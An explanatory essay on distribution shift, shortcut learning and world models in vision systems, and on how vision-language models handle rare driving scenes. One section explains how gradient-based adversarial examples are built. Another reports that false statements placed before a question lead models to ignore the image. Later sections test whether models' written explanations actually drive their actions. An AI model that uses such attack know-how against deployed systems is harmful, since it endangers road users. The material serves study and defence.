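Apperceptive's *Computer vision is badly defined*, an essay by a former developer of perception software for self-driving cars, explains the usual training method using buses as an example. Developers collect a few hundred thousand pictures of buses and a similar number without buses, and hold back about a tenth for testing. The program learns whatever patterns distinguish the two sets. If most of the pictured buses are beside a kerb, the program will treat a kerb as evidence of a bus.

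In mathematical terms, training adjusts a model f to make this average as small as possible:

average error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of training examples, xᵢ is one picture, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between the model's output and the label. Only the n examples appear in the formula, so two models that give the same outputs for all of them have the same average error, even if one classifies every bus in the snow as a building. Which of the two models training produces depends on other factors, such as the network's design and its random starting values. Researchers call a learner's tendency to favour some solutions over others its inductive bias.

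An average also gives little weight to rare situations. Suppose one frame in 10,000 shows a person directing traffic. Model A gets all of these frames right and 1% of the ordinary frames wrong. Model B gets all the rare frames wrong, but only 0.9% of the ordinary ones. Model B's average error is about 0.91%, compared with 1.00% for model A, so training favours model B. Developers can counter this by collecting more rare scenes or giving them more weight, but only for situations they have thought of.

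### Changed inputs and changed meanings

Let P(x) be the probability of meeting an input x, such as a camera image, and let P(y | x) be the probability that y is the right answer for it. Together they determine how often each pair of input and answer occurs:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Either part can change after training.

If a car learns in Phoenix and then drives in Minneapolis in January, the distribution of its inputs, P(x), changes. Snow hides the lane markings and people wear thick coats. But a person in a thick coat is still a pedestrian, so the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. This is called covariate shift. It can also happen when only the mix of familiar scenes changes. Suppose a detector makes errors in 2% of daytime frames and 20% of night-time frames. If the share of driving done at night rises from 5% to 50%, its overall error rate rises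 from 2.9% to 11%.

If a car learns in California and then drives in New York City, it faces concept shift, because P(y | x) changes for right turns. California generally lets drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, while New York City forbids it unless a sign allows it. The same picture of a red light and an empty crossing therefore requires different actions in the two places. More Californian pictures or a better camera would not help. The system needs another input, such as its location. The correct action for a given picture and location stays the same, so the remaining shift is a covariate shift.

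### Shortcuts and equally good models

A covariate shift can expose a shortcut, such as relying on orange vests to recognise people who direct traffic. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) gives the example of a classifier that recognises cows in pastures but misses them in unusual surroundings because it relies on the grass.

It is often hard to prove that a model uses a particular shortcut. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested for one by training versions of the image-text model CLIP on different data. They measured how often each version correctly named objects in sketches. A version trained on photographs, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, got 30.1% right. Adding sketches of other objects to the training data lowered this to 28.1%.

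The researchers suspected that the model had learned to treat every sketch as one of the objects it had already seen sketched. They replaced the added sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers, so this shortcut could no longer lead to a wrong choice. Accuracy rose to 36.9%.

The form of the training can also create a shortcut. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, use a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write the path that reaches a given end point. In ordinary training, the model is given the correct path so far each time it predicts the next stop, so after the first step it only has to look up which stop comes after the last one. Only one step in each example, the choice at the centre, requires looking ahead to the goal. Models trained this way struggle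 with the puzzle. When Teoh and colleagues also trained a model to predict its own next internal state, it solved nearly all of the puzzles.

Sometimes a good solution and a shortcut fit the data equally well. Suppose a test contains 1,000 people directing traffic, 990 of them in vests. Model V relies on the vest and recognises 990 people. Model M relies on the arm movement and also recognises 990, because it misclassifies ten of the movements. Now suppose that at crash scenes only 200 of 1,000 people directing traffic wear vests. Model V recognises 20% of the 1,000, while model M still recognises about 99%. More test pictures from the original source would not have revealed this difference.

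Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification, meaning that the training task does not determine which of many equally accurate models will result. In one experiment, image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures. Their accuracy differed much more on deliberately degraded pictures. A developer who sees a good score on ordinary pictures therefore doesn't know how well the model will handle degraded ones.

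### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Street navigation is convenient for studying these problems because the correct map is available. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, took pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave the start, the destination, a list of directions such as "N" or "SW", and a marker for the end of the ride. The models were transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They learned to predict the next direction and never received the map.

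One model learned from the shortest routes. A second learned from routes that were shortest after the street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic. The third learned from random walks through the city that ended at the destination.

For new pairs of start and destination, 96% to 99% of the models' routes followed real streets all the way. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly all of the models' top-ranked next turns were legal. A simple program could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the models' internal numbers in more than 90% of cases.

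Vafa and colleagues argue that making legal next turns is weak evidence that a model has learned a map. They illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

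They therefore tested whether the models treated two routes to the same place alike. Two taxis that reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination can follow exactly the same directions from there. The random-walk model was consistent with this in only about half of the situations tested, the shortest-route model in 10% and the traffic model in 5%.

The researchers also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Their program added a false street only when real streets could not explain a route. The map from the random-walk model included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. To check whether a few slips could have caused this, the researchers randomly changed directions in correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map from these altered routes was much closer to the real one.

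The last test introduced detours. At each turn there was a set chance that the program would replace the model's choice with a random legal turn, and the model had to continue from there. It was always still possible to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that remained valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
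| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest-route model's fall from 99% to 69% suggests that a single wrong turn was usually enough to ruin a route. Its training examples contained about 40 items on average, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect only about a third of rides, and roughly that proportion failed. The random-walk model handled detours much better. When the program forced the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability, again with a 75% chance, the model's share of valid routes fell to 51%.

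### A good map and a lost driver

For two years the impossible map of Manhattan was a standard example of good performance without a matching internal model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then looked inside the random-walk model and found that it did contain an accurate map. (Two of them also proposed the Proxy Hypothesis about understanding.)

For each intersection, they averaged the model's internal numbers over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a pattern that stands for that intersection. On new rides, these patterns identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. A related test recovered the next intersection along a street in 89.2% of cases.

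Researchers might be able to read a pattern that doesn't affect the model's choices. To test for this, Beckmann and colleagues replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the turn that would have been right from the substituted position. It chose that turn in only 8% of trials when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection, and never when they left the pattern unchanged.

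They also found what they call a goal compass, which represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still chose legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations, so these two abilities depended on different parts of the model's processing.

The model had a good map but still produced impossible routes because its internal patterns for different intersections overlap. It has to store thousands of intersections in a limited set of numbers. Normally the signal for the current position is strong enough that the overlap doesn't matter, but it weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides are like this, compared with 5.4% in the rides used to draw the map. When the signal is weak, the pattern for another intersection can override it, and the model may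 choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual position.

This explanation also fits the earlier check with random errors. Mistakes from losing track of position are not spread evenly over a ride, so they could distort the reconstructed map more than random changes do. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal throughout, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9% in their version of the test, so many failures remained.

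The shortest-route model still clearly performs well without a matching map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in it, and their test for streets succeeded in 23.5% of cases. For the model trained with simulated traffic, the figures were 17.1% and 12.2%. Both models had a working goal compass. A sense of direction and familiarity with common stretches of road may be enough to produce shortest routes, as long as the taxi isn't forced off them. The earlier program could locate the taxi in 91% of cases in the shortest-route model, but it used a different method and counted positions within rides, so the results are not directly comparable.

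On a model-based account, as Chen and colleagues define it, the shortest-route model's lack of a map would count against understanding even on rides it completes perfectly. The random-walk model shows that bad routes do not always indicate a bad map.

Training methods matter too. Teoh and colleagues trained models on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. With a 75% chance of a random detour at each turn, 85% of routes were valid after ordinary training. Training the model to also predict its own next internal state raised this to 95%, as did training it to predict several future turns at once. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports that a method of that kind made routes more robust. Some of the fragility in the original study therefore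 came from the length and method of training. Beckmann and colleagues consider the choice of training routes the most important factor.

Members of the original group have since asked a different question, whether a model applies what it has learned to a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the simulated orbits of planets in ten million solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then gave it further training to predict the force on each planet, which follows Newton's law:

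F ∝ m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. The predicted forces were inaccurate. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched them, they got a different one for each of five sets of solar systems, and some of these formulas did not include distance. A model given the masses, positions and velocities directly did recover Newton's law.

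This test measures what a model learns easily, so Newton's law might still be present in a form that the further training failed to use. Even so, the orbit model's success did not transfer to a closely related task. In the same study, models of the board game Othello tended to group different boards that allowed the same next moves. The taxi model also forms similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns, but Beckmann and colleagues found that this can be useful, because a model that mistakes one such intersection for another will still choose a legal turn.

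### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

The taxi researchers knew exactly which routes their models had learned from, but it is hard to tell whether any test picture is new to a VLM trained on billions of web pictures. For years, researchers measured robustness with ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and similar damage to pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the web is full of blurred and noisy pictures. A web-trained model that does well on ImageNet-C may have learned from pictures with the same kinds of damage.

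Li and colleagues therefore invented six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of smaller, unrelated pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and had 19 people classify distorted pictures in a laboratory. The best models matched the best people on three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three, although people did better on the most severe version of the vertical-line distortion.

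That result weakens any general claim that machines fail on unfamiliar pictures where people succeed. But the models and people often made mistakes on different pictures, and Li and colleagues think the models probably used cues such as background pixels. The comparison also covers only one task, choosing among 16 kinds of object, while a driver has to do more than name the objects in view.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that CLIP's robustness depends partly on how closely test images resemble its training data. CLIP correctly classified 35% of test sketches that had no close match in its training data, and up to 69% of those with a near duplicate.

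They then removed 8.3 million training pictures that were closer to the test sketches than anything in ImageNet was, and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. They would have expected an ImageNet-trained model with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs to score about 14%. Near copies of the test pictures therefore could not explain most of CLIP's success.

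The reduced collection still contained many sketches, though. For a test sketch of a dog, for example, the researchers had removed similar sketches of dogs but not sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar pictures had remained. They built a new collection of 57 million pictures, meant to contain only natural images, and compared it with an equally large random sample of web pictures.

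CLIP scored 17.8% on drawings and other artistic pictures after training on the natural images, and 39.6% after training on the mixed sample. The model trained on natural images did slightly better on natural images (39.7% against 37.0%), so it was not worse in general. CLIP could still recognize test pictures without training on near copies of them, but it did much worse when it had not trained on any pictures in their style.

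Kempf and colleagues' results fall between these two. A model they trained almost entirely on photographs correctly named 19.5% of the test sketches. Adding several other styles, but no sketches, to the training data raised this to 30.1%, and a model also trained on sketches of the tested objects reached 44.3%. The added variety closed a little under half of the gap, but it did not help with very simple line drawings, which shared few features with the other styles. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) likewise warns that current tests may overestimate how well CLIP handles truly new pictures.

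The same uncertainty applies to road scenes. If a VLM correctly describes a lorry lying across a motorway, it may have generalised from upright lorries, or its training data may have included news photographs of crashes. If the training data are secret, nobody outside the company that trained the model can check which explanation is right.

### Familiar objects in unusual poses

An overturned lorry differs from an ordinary one mainly in its orientation. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) rotated three-dimensional computer models of everyday objects and vehicles to see when an image classifier would stop recognising them. The classifier gave the wrong label in 97% of possible poses for objects it easily recognised in their usual positions. It also labelled a photograph of an overturned school bus as a snowplough.

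Web-scale training reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. ObjectNet is a test set of household objects shown from unusual angles and in unusual positions. In the 2023 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, CLIP scored 68.7% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 44.0% on ObjectNet. Removing the training pictures most similar to ObjectNet changed the ObjectNet score by less than half a point.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) found in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* that people recognised rotated objects very well when they could look for long enough. Most of the networks and VLMs they tested did much worse on unusual poses, with Gemini 1.5 as a notable exception. When people saw each picture only briefly, their accuracy fell to about the level of the networks, although they made different mistakes. People seem to do further processing after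 the first glance, which an ordinary image classifier cannot do because it processes each picture once. The models in both studies are now old, and the result for Gemini suggests that this brittleness is not a permanent limit.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail, often too slightly for a person to notice. To make one, an attacker calculates how each pixel affects the model's answer and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. A small colour picture contains about 150,000 pixel values. If each change raises the score of a wrong label by 0.0001, and the effects add up, the score rises by 15. That multiplies the odds of the wrong label by e¹⁵, or about three million.

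Such changes look meaningless to people, but they can contain patterns that help to predict what a picture shows. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered pictures so that a model would mistake, say, a dog for a cat, and then labelled the altered dog "cat". To a person, the resulting collection was full of wrong labels, but a new model trained on it could recognise ordinary cats far better than chance. It must have learned to do so from the invisible changes, because the pictures labelled "cat" looked to people like other animals.

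In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a model but contained no such useful patterns. Adversarial examples can therefore occur with or without these patterns. An adversarial failure shows that a model and a person rely on different features, but we need further tests to tell whether the model's features carry real information.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

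If a system could recognise that a scene was unfamiliar, it could slow down or ask for help. Methods for doing this are called OOD detection. The simplest one uses the highest probability that the model gives to any label:

s(x) = max P(y | x)

The system raises an alarm when s(x) falls below a chosen threshold. This catches unfamiliar inputs on which the model has low confidence, but misses those that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

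Confidence can even increase as an input moves away from the training data. Suppose a model has to choose between "bus" and "not a bus" and relies on the amount of yellow in the picture, a. It calculates:

P(bus) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a))

A typical bus in the training data has a = 1, which gives a probability of 88%. A yellow digger that fills the camera's view might have a = 4, which gives 99.97%. The digger is unlike anything in the training data, but the model is more confident about it than about a typical bus. The probabilities also have to add up to 1 over the labels the model was trained on, so the digger must get one of those labels.

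Other detectors compare the model's internal numbers for a new input with those from training, and raise an alarm when the distance is large. They can detect only differences that the model represents. If a model identifies people directing traffic by their vests, its numbers for a helper in a grey coat will be close to those for ordinary pedestrians in training, so the detector raises no alarm while the car ignores the helper's signal. A detector that examines only the picture also can't detect that a red light means something different in New York City than in California, because the picture itself is familiar.

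The taxi model's position signal was often weak before an illegal turn, so a monitor could give a more specific warning by watching that signal instead of the model's confidence in its answer. But in about a quarter of the illegal turns Beckmann and colleagues analysed, the correct intersection still had the strongest signal, and patterns for other intersections influenced the choice anyway. Finding the signal also required a complete map of the model's world, which nobody has for a public road.

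False alarms also limit how useful a detector of unfamiliar scenes can be. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of these frames while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. In a million frames, it would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 530 would be real. A car that braked at every alarm would endanger the cars behind it. If its developers raise the alarm threshold to prevent this, the detector will miss more unfamiliar scenes.

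## How vision-language models perform on rare and degraded driving scenes

An OOD detector can flag an unfamiliar scene, but it can't describe what is unusual. A VLM can, and its description might help a car decide whether to brake, drive round something or ignore it. Early trials of GPT-4V, the image-reading model OpenAI released in 2023, were encouraging. In selected examples, the model gave fluent and often sensible descriptions of odd road scenes, though it also misread traffic lights and confused directions.

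Such a description is useful to a car only if the model detects the unusual thing, bases its answer on the camera images, and drives according to its conclusions. Later studies have tested each of these abilities.

### Noticing what is out of place

A lorry carrying a set of traffic lights combines familiar objects in a misleading way. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SAVANT*, call this a semantic anomaly: each object is recognisable, but its place, state or relation to other objects goes against common sense. They screened more than 30 models on a set of 100 real road pictures, half of them anomalous, asking only whether the scene was anomalous. These are some of the results, in per cent:

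| Model | Accuracy | Anomalies found | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 70 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 83 | 77 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 60 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75 | 64 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68 | 38 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 | 48 | 55 |

Even the best models missed about a quarter of the anomalies, but a model that answered "no" may still have seen the strange object. Claude Opus 4.1 reported few anomalies and was nearly always right when it did, so it may have applied a stricter standard for what counts as anomalous.

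Gemini 2.0 Flash found more anomalies when the researchers had it describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately, then judge the picture together with those descriptions. With optimised prompts, this procedure raised the share of anomalies it found from 62% to 90% and lowered the rate of false alarms on ordinary scenes from about 16% to 13%. The model could therefore find many anomalies that it missed when asked a single simple question. With guidance but no written descriptions, it found 94% of anomalies but also flagged about 38% of ordinary scenes.

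Brusnicki and colleagues then trained the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B on labelled pictures, which raised its accuracy from 55% to 94%. The training and test pictures came from the same collection, and for both sets Gemini drafted the labels and people corrected them. The trained model may have learned what these labellers treated as anomalous, which might not transfer to other roads. But it is faster than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 25 seconds per picture on average. A car moving at 8 metres per second travels 200 metres in that time.

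Gestures are harder because the model has to interpret what it notices. Bossen and colleagues tested three small open models on eight short videos of one actor in front of a white wall. They cut the videos into eight-frame segments of about a quarter of a second and had the models choose among nine labels such as "stop", "reverse" and "hail". They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most examples of each gesture with few false alarms. VideoLLaMA3 scored 0.39, Qwen2 0.17 and VideoLLaMA2 0.14. Captions written by licensed drivers scored 0.70, so the segments were difficult for people too.

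Qwen2 chose "stop" for 56 of the 62 segments and "hail" for the other six, so it hardly distinguished between the gestures. A car that followed its answers might still look careful, because it would stop for almost every gesture.

For *Robusto-1 Dataset* (2025), Cusipuma, Ortega and colleagues collected 285 dashcam videos in three Peruvian cities, where stray dogs, three-wheeled taxis and unpaved roads are common, and took 200 five-second clips from them. In their first experiment, nine Peruvian volunteers and six VLMs answered 15 questions about each of only seven clips, including how hazardous the scene was and what would have had to happen for a crash to occur.

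The researchers measured how similar the answers were without grading them as right or wrong. The models' answers resembled one another on every type of question, and especially on hypothetical ones. People's answers were similar on multiple-choice questions but differed widely on hypothetical ones. If models tend to give the same answers, a second VLM may be a poor check on the first, because it may repeat the same mistake. The experiment provides less evidence about how people and models compare in unfamiliar conditions, since the volunteers probably knew these kinds of streets.

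### Answering without the picture

Researchers can test whether a model's answers depend on a picture by damaging the picture or removing it. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) did both in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, using their DriveBench test of 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-and-answer pairs. They tested 12 models, none newer than 2024, on images with 15 kinds of damage, including fog, snow, water on the lens, a failed camera and data errors, and on completely black images.

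One set of questions asked how a particular object was moving and offered three possible answers, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| | Clear picture | Black picture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
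| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

With clear pictures, the models all scored between 54% and 60%. When the pictures were black, GPT-4o did just as well, while Qwen2-VL-72B lost more than half its accuracy. Qwen2-VL-72B's result is more reassuring, because a model that uses the picture should do badly without it or, ideally, decline to answer.

The questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the frame, so a model could use these clues to guess the most likely movement. In the older dataset that Xie and colleagues started from, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own behaviour. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers to make this shortcut less useful, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "Going ahead" regardless of the kind of damage to the image.

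The problem was even harder to detect in open-ended questions about planning. Another language model graded the answers out of 100, and GPT-4o's averaged 75.8 with clear pictures, 75.4 with damaged ones and 73.2 with none. Advice to keep a safe distance or be cautious suits almost any road, so a grader can find it reasonable even if the model saw nothing.

Stable scores in fog and snow are ambiguous evidence of robustness, because a model might recover the useful information from a poor picture or might never have used the picture. People's scores on questions about the car's behaviour fell from 69.5 to 54.1 when the pictures were damaged, which suggests that the damage removed useful information.

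Some models could detect the damage but didn't take it into account. When asked directly, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 identified weather-related damage 69.7% of the time, yet its answers about driving hardly changed. When a question mentioned the damage, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 8 points for snow and 13 for darkness. Xie and colleagues found that models expressed more uncertainty when given such questions, sometimes replying that they couldn't answer from the picture. These replies get no credit on the test, though they may be what a car needs.

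In *AUTOTRUST*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested expressions of doubt more directly. After each answer, they asked the model, "Are you sure you accurately answered the question?" A model earned credit for expressing certainty about a right answer or doubt about a wrong one. They compared four models specialised for driving with two general ones, LLaVA-v1.6 and GPT-4o-mini.

The specialised model DriveLM-Challenge got the highest score for uncertainty, 71%, although only 35% of its original answers were right. It expressed doubt about nearly all of its answers. A model with the same accuracy that expressed doubt about every answer would score 65% without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. LLaVA-v1.6, by contrast, answered wrongly 46% of the time and expressed confidence in almost all of those wrong answers.

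GPT-4o-mini expressed uncertainty more selectively, but the signal was not much more useful. The published averages imply that it expressed uncertainty in about 36% of its wrong answers and 33% of its right ones. A car that requested help whenever the model expressed uncertainty would miss most of the errors and send many unnecessary requests.

Hua and colleagues also tested robustness with about 12,000 questions on scenes that included accidents, rain, snow, fog and night driving. The specialised models did notably worse than the general ones. In another test, when a false statement came before the question, the models often followed it rather than the picture. On one set of Japanese road scenes, such statements reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 72% to 40% and LLaVA-v1.6's from 70% to 27%.

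These were small or early models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But newer models can also rely on expectation, as GPT-5 did with the altered illusions.

### From seeing to deciding

A model may describe a scene correctly and still choose the wrong action. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,650 questions about front-camera pictures, covering individual objects, the whole scene and the driving decision. Two experienced drivers labelled each item, and a third person settled any disagreement.

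GPT-4.1 had the best overall score. It identified the weather and lighting correctly in 93% of cases and the object that mattered most to the decision in 67%. But it identified special factors such as roadworks or accidents in only 46%, chose the best action in 57%, and correctly judged the safety of a proposed action in 52%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26%, 49% and 55% on those last three tasks. Questions about special factors could have several right answers, which may explain part of the drop.

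The leading models made better decisions in high-risk scenes than across the full set, perhaps because obvious danger often makes the right action obvious too. If so, good decisions in high-risk scenes would be weak evidence that the models can handle quieter ones, such as those where a row of cones subtly changes who has priority.

Tang and colleagues also examined whether good performance on objects and scenes correlated with good decisions. In two Qwen models, most correlations between the tasks were between −0.2 and 0.2, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect positive one. Some independence is expected, since a cloudy sky seldom determines what a driver should do.

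Their test with 60 pairs of very similar pictures gives more specific evidence. If a model's successes were independent, one that chose the right action for half of the pictures would get both right in a quarter of the pairs. Almost every model got both right less often than expected from its accuracy, although 60 pairs are too few to measure small shortfalls reliably. The researchers suspect that irrelevant features shared by the two pictures influenced the answers.

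*CausalDriveBench* (2026), by Chembu, Rao and colleagues, tests whether models can identify which visible things affect the car. In one example, a car approaches a green light with a pedestrian near the crossing and a parked vehicle at the roadside. The light is active because it is the reason the car proceeds. The pedestrian is dormant because they do not affect the car now but would if they stepped into the road. The parked vehicle is a distractor because it has no plausible effect on the car's current behaviour.

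The researchers tested 13 models, most with about 8 billion parameters, on 7,285 questions about such relations. The best, a general model named Cosmos-Reason-2, got 70.6% right, compared with 45.8% for guessing. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model with the same underlying language model, got only 36.9%. Specialised training may have damaged its ability to answer such questions, but the test also counted unreadable answers as wrong. A score so far below guessing suggests that the format of its replies was part of the problem.

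Models that answered the questions well did not tend to predict more accurate paths. UniDrive-VLA's paths were the closest to the ones people had driven, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but the model ranked seventh on the questions. Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and error in the paths was −0.1, but with so few models, that result is compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction.

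A larger and newer model also had difficulty with cause and effect. Chembu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to draft a diagram of the causal relations in each scene, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of the 3,189 diagrams. Most corrections changed an object's causal status, usually by relabeling a supposed cause as a distractor. The researchers note that their prompts may have contributed to the errors.

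### Changing the reasoning to see whether the path changes

Researchers can test whether a vision-language-action model's written explanation controls its path by changing the text while keeping the camera images the same, then checking whether the path changes.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) altered the explanations in four published driving models. In one example, they replaced "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" with a statement that the way is clear and the car should keep its speed. They also deleted explanations, replaced them with meaningless filler, and inserted decisions from other scenes.

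Even a harmless change of wording can move a path slightly. The researchers therefore measured how far each path moved from the original, on average over all its points, and subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning:

effect = d(edited) − d(paraphrased)

If a reversed decision moved the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3, for example, the effect of the changed meaning would be 0.6 metres. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average effects in metres:

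| Model | Explanation deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten to differ | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

(ORION's results come from a different set of scenes.)

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having some normal text than on its meaning. Changing the meaning of ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of its text, but the largest effect was only about a fifth as large as that of blanking the cameras. Deleting its explanation changed the car's path barely more than paraphrasing it did. A false explanation could therefore change the car's path, but the model didn't need the true explanation to find the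 original one.

The text's effect looks small next to that of blank cameras partly because blanking the cameras removes the entire view of the road. Some of the edited decisions also call for only small movements, such as passing an obstacle slightly to the left or right. Ignoring a false sentence may also be sensible. If the cameras show a pedestrian on a crossing that the text describes as clear, the car should follow the camera images. Weak dependence on the text is a problem for anyone who relies on the explanation, but it doesn't make the driving unsafe.

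Chembu and colleagues tried a similar replacement in a single scene, and Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change. The averages from Manalu and colleagues are better evidence because they cover up to 349 real driving events for this model.

In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues edited the picture instead, removing an object that the model had given as a reason for its action, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. They prepared 104 to 164 such objects for each of three models. The new explanations consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, so the text depended on the picture in this respect. But the path did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from moving right to moving left, while its path stayed almost the same.

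AutoVLA's unedited explanations matched the direction of its paths more often than Alpamayo-1.5's did. When AutoVLA's text specified left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one collection. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. This measure may be too strict for small movements, because a car that moves slightly left on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of where it started.

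AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but changing the text had relatively little effect on the driving. This may be because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could influence the text and the path separately.

These results are recent and the four models tested are specialised, but all four are open and fairly small. They do not include NVIDIA's larger Alpamayo 2 Super or the software in Waymo's cars, where written reasoning may play a different role.

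### Does written reasoning improve driving?

NVIDIA's researchers reported in their paper on Alpamayo-R1 that the model's planning accuracy on difficult cases was up to 12% better than that of a version trained to produce only a path. NVIDIA was testing its own model, and the result measures how well the model drives, not whether its explanations are accurate.

The gain may be compatible with the weak effects of editing the text. Training a model to state the reasons for a decision could improve its internal representations of pedestrians, cones and signals. The path generator could then use those representations directly, even if it made little use of the finished text.

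A study by Song and colleagues, summarised by Manalu and colleagues, suggests that reasoning plays a smaller role. Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning, camera images and the text that normally accompanies the images. Planning could remain good without the reasoning or even the images, but it got worse without the text. They proposed that the reasoning is a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of the plan. Because they compared differently trained models, they could not show whether a particular model follows its own explanation.

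Written descriptions clearly helped Gemini 2.0 Flash detect anomalies, but the small Qwen model in SAVANT did better without them after training. It reached 94% accuracy when it answered directly and 84% when it described the scene first. Brusnicki and colleagues suggest that the two-step version had more to learn and may have needed longer training.

### What a plausible explanation establishes

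Suppose a car stops at roadworks and its model outputs, "Waiting because the worker has not turned towards us." If the worker is facing away, the description is true, but the model might have based it on what usually happens at roadworks. Removing the worker from the picture, or turning them round, would show whether the description depends on the worker.

If the description changes correctly, that is evidence that the model has registered the worker, but the car may still have stopped for another reason. Editing only the text may not show why it stopped. If a false report of a wave makes the car set off, the text can control the car, which would be dangerous if the model ever misread the worker. If the car stays put, it may have ignored the text or used the cameras to correct it. A car that sets off only when the worker in the picture turns and waves has responded to the worker, even if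 its explanation doesn't mention the wave.

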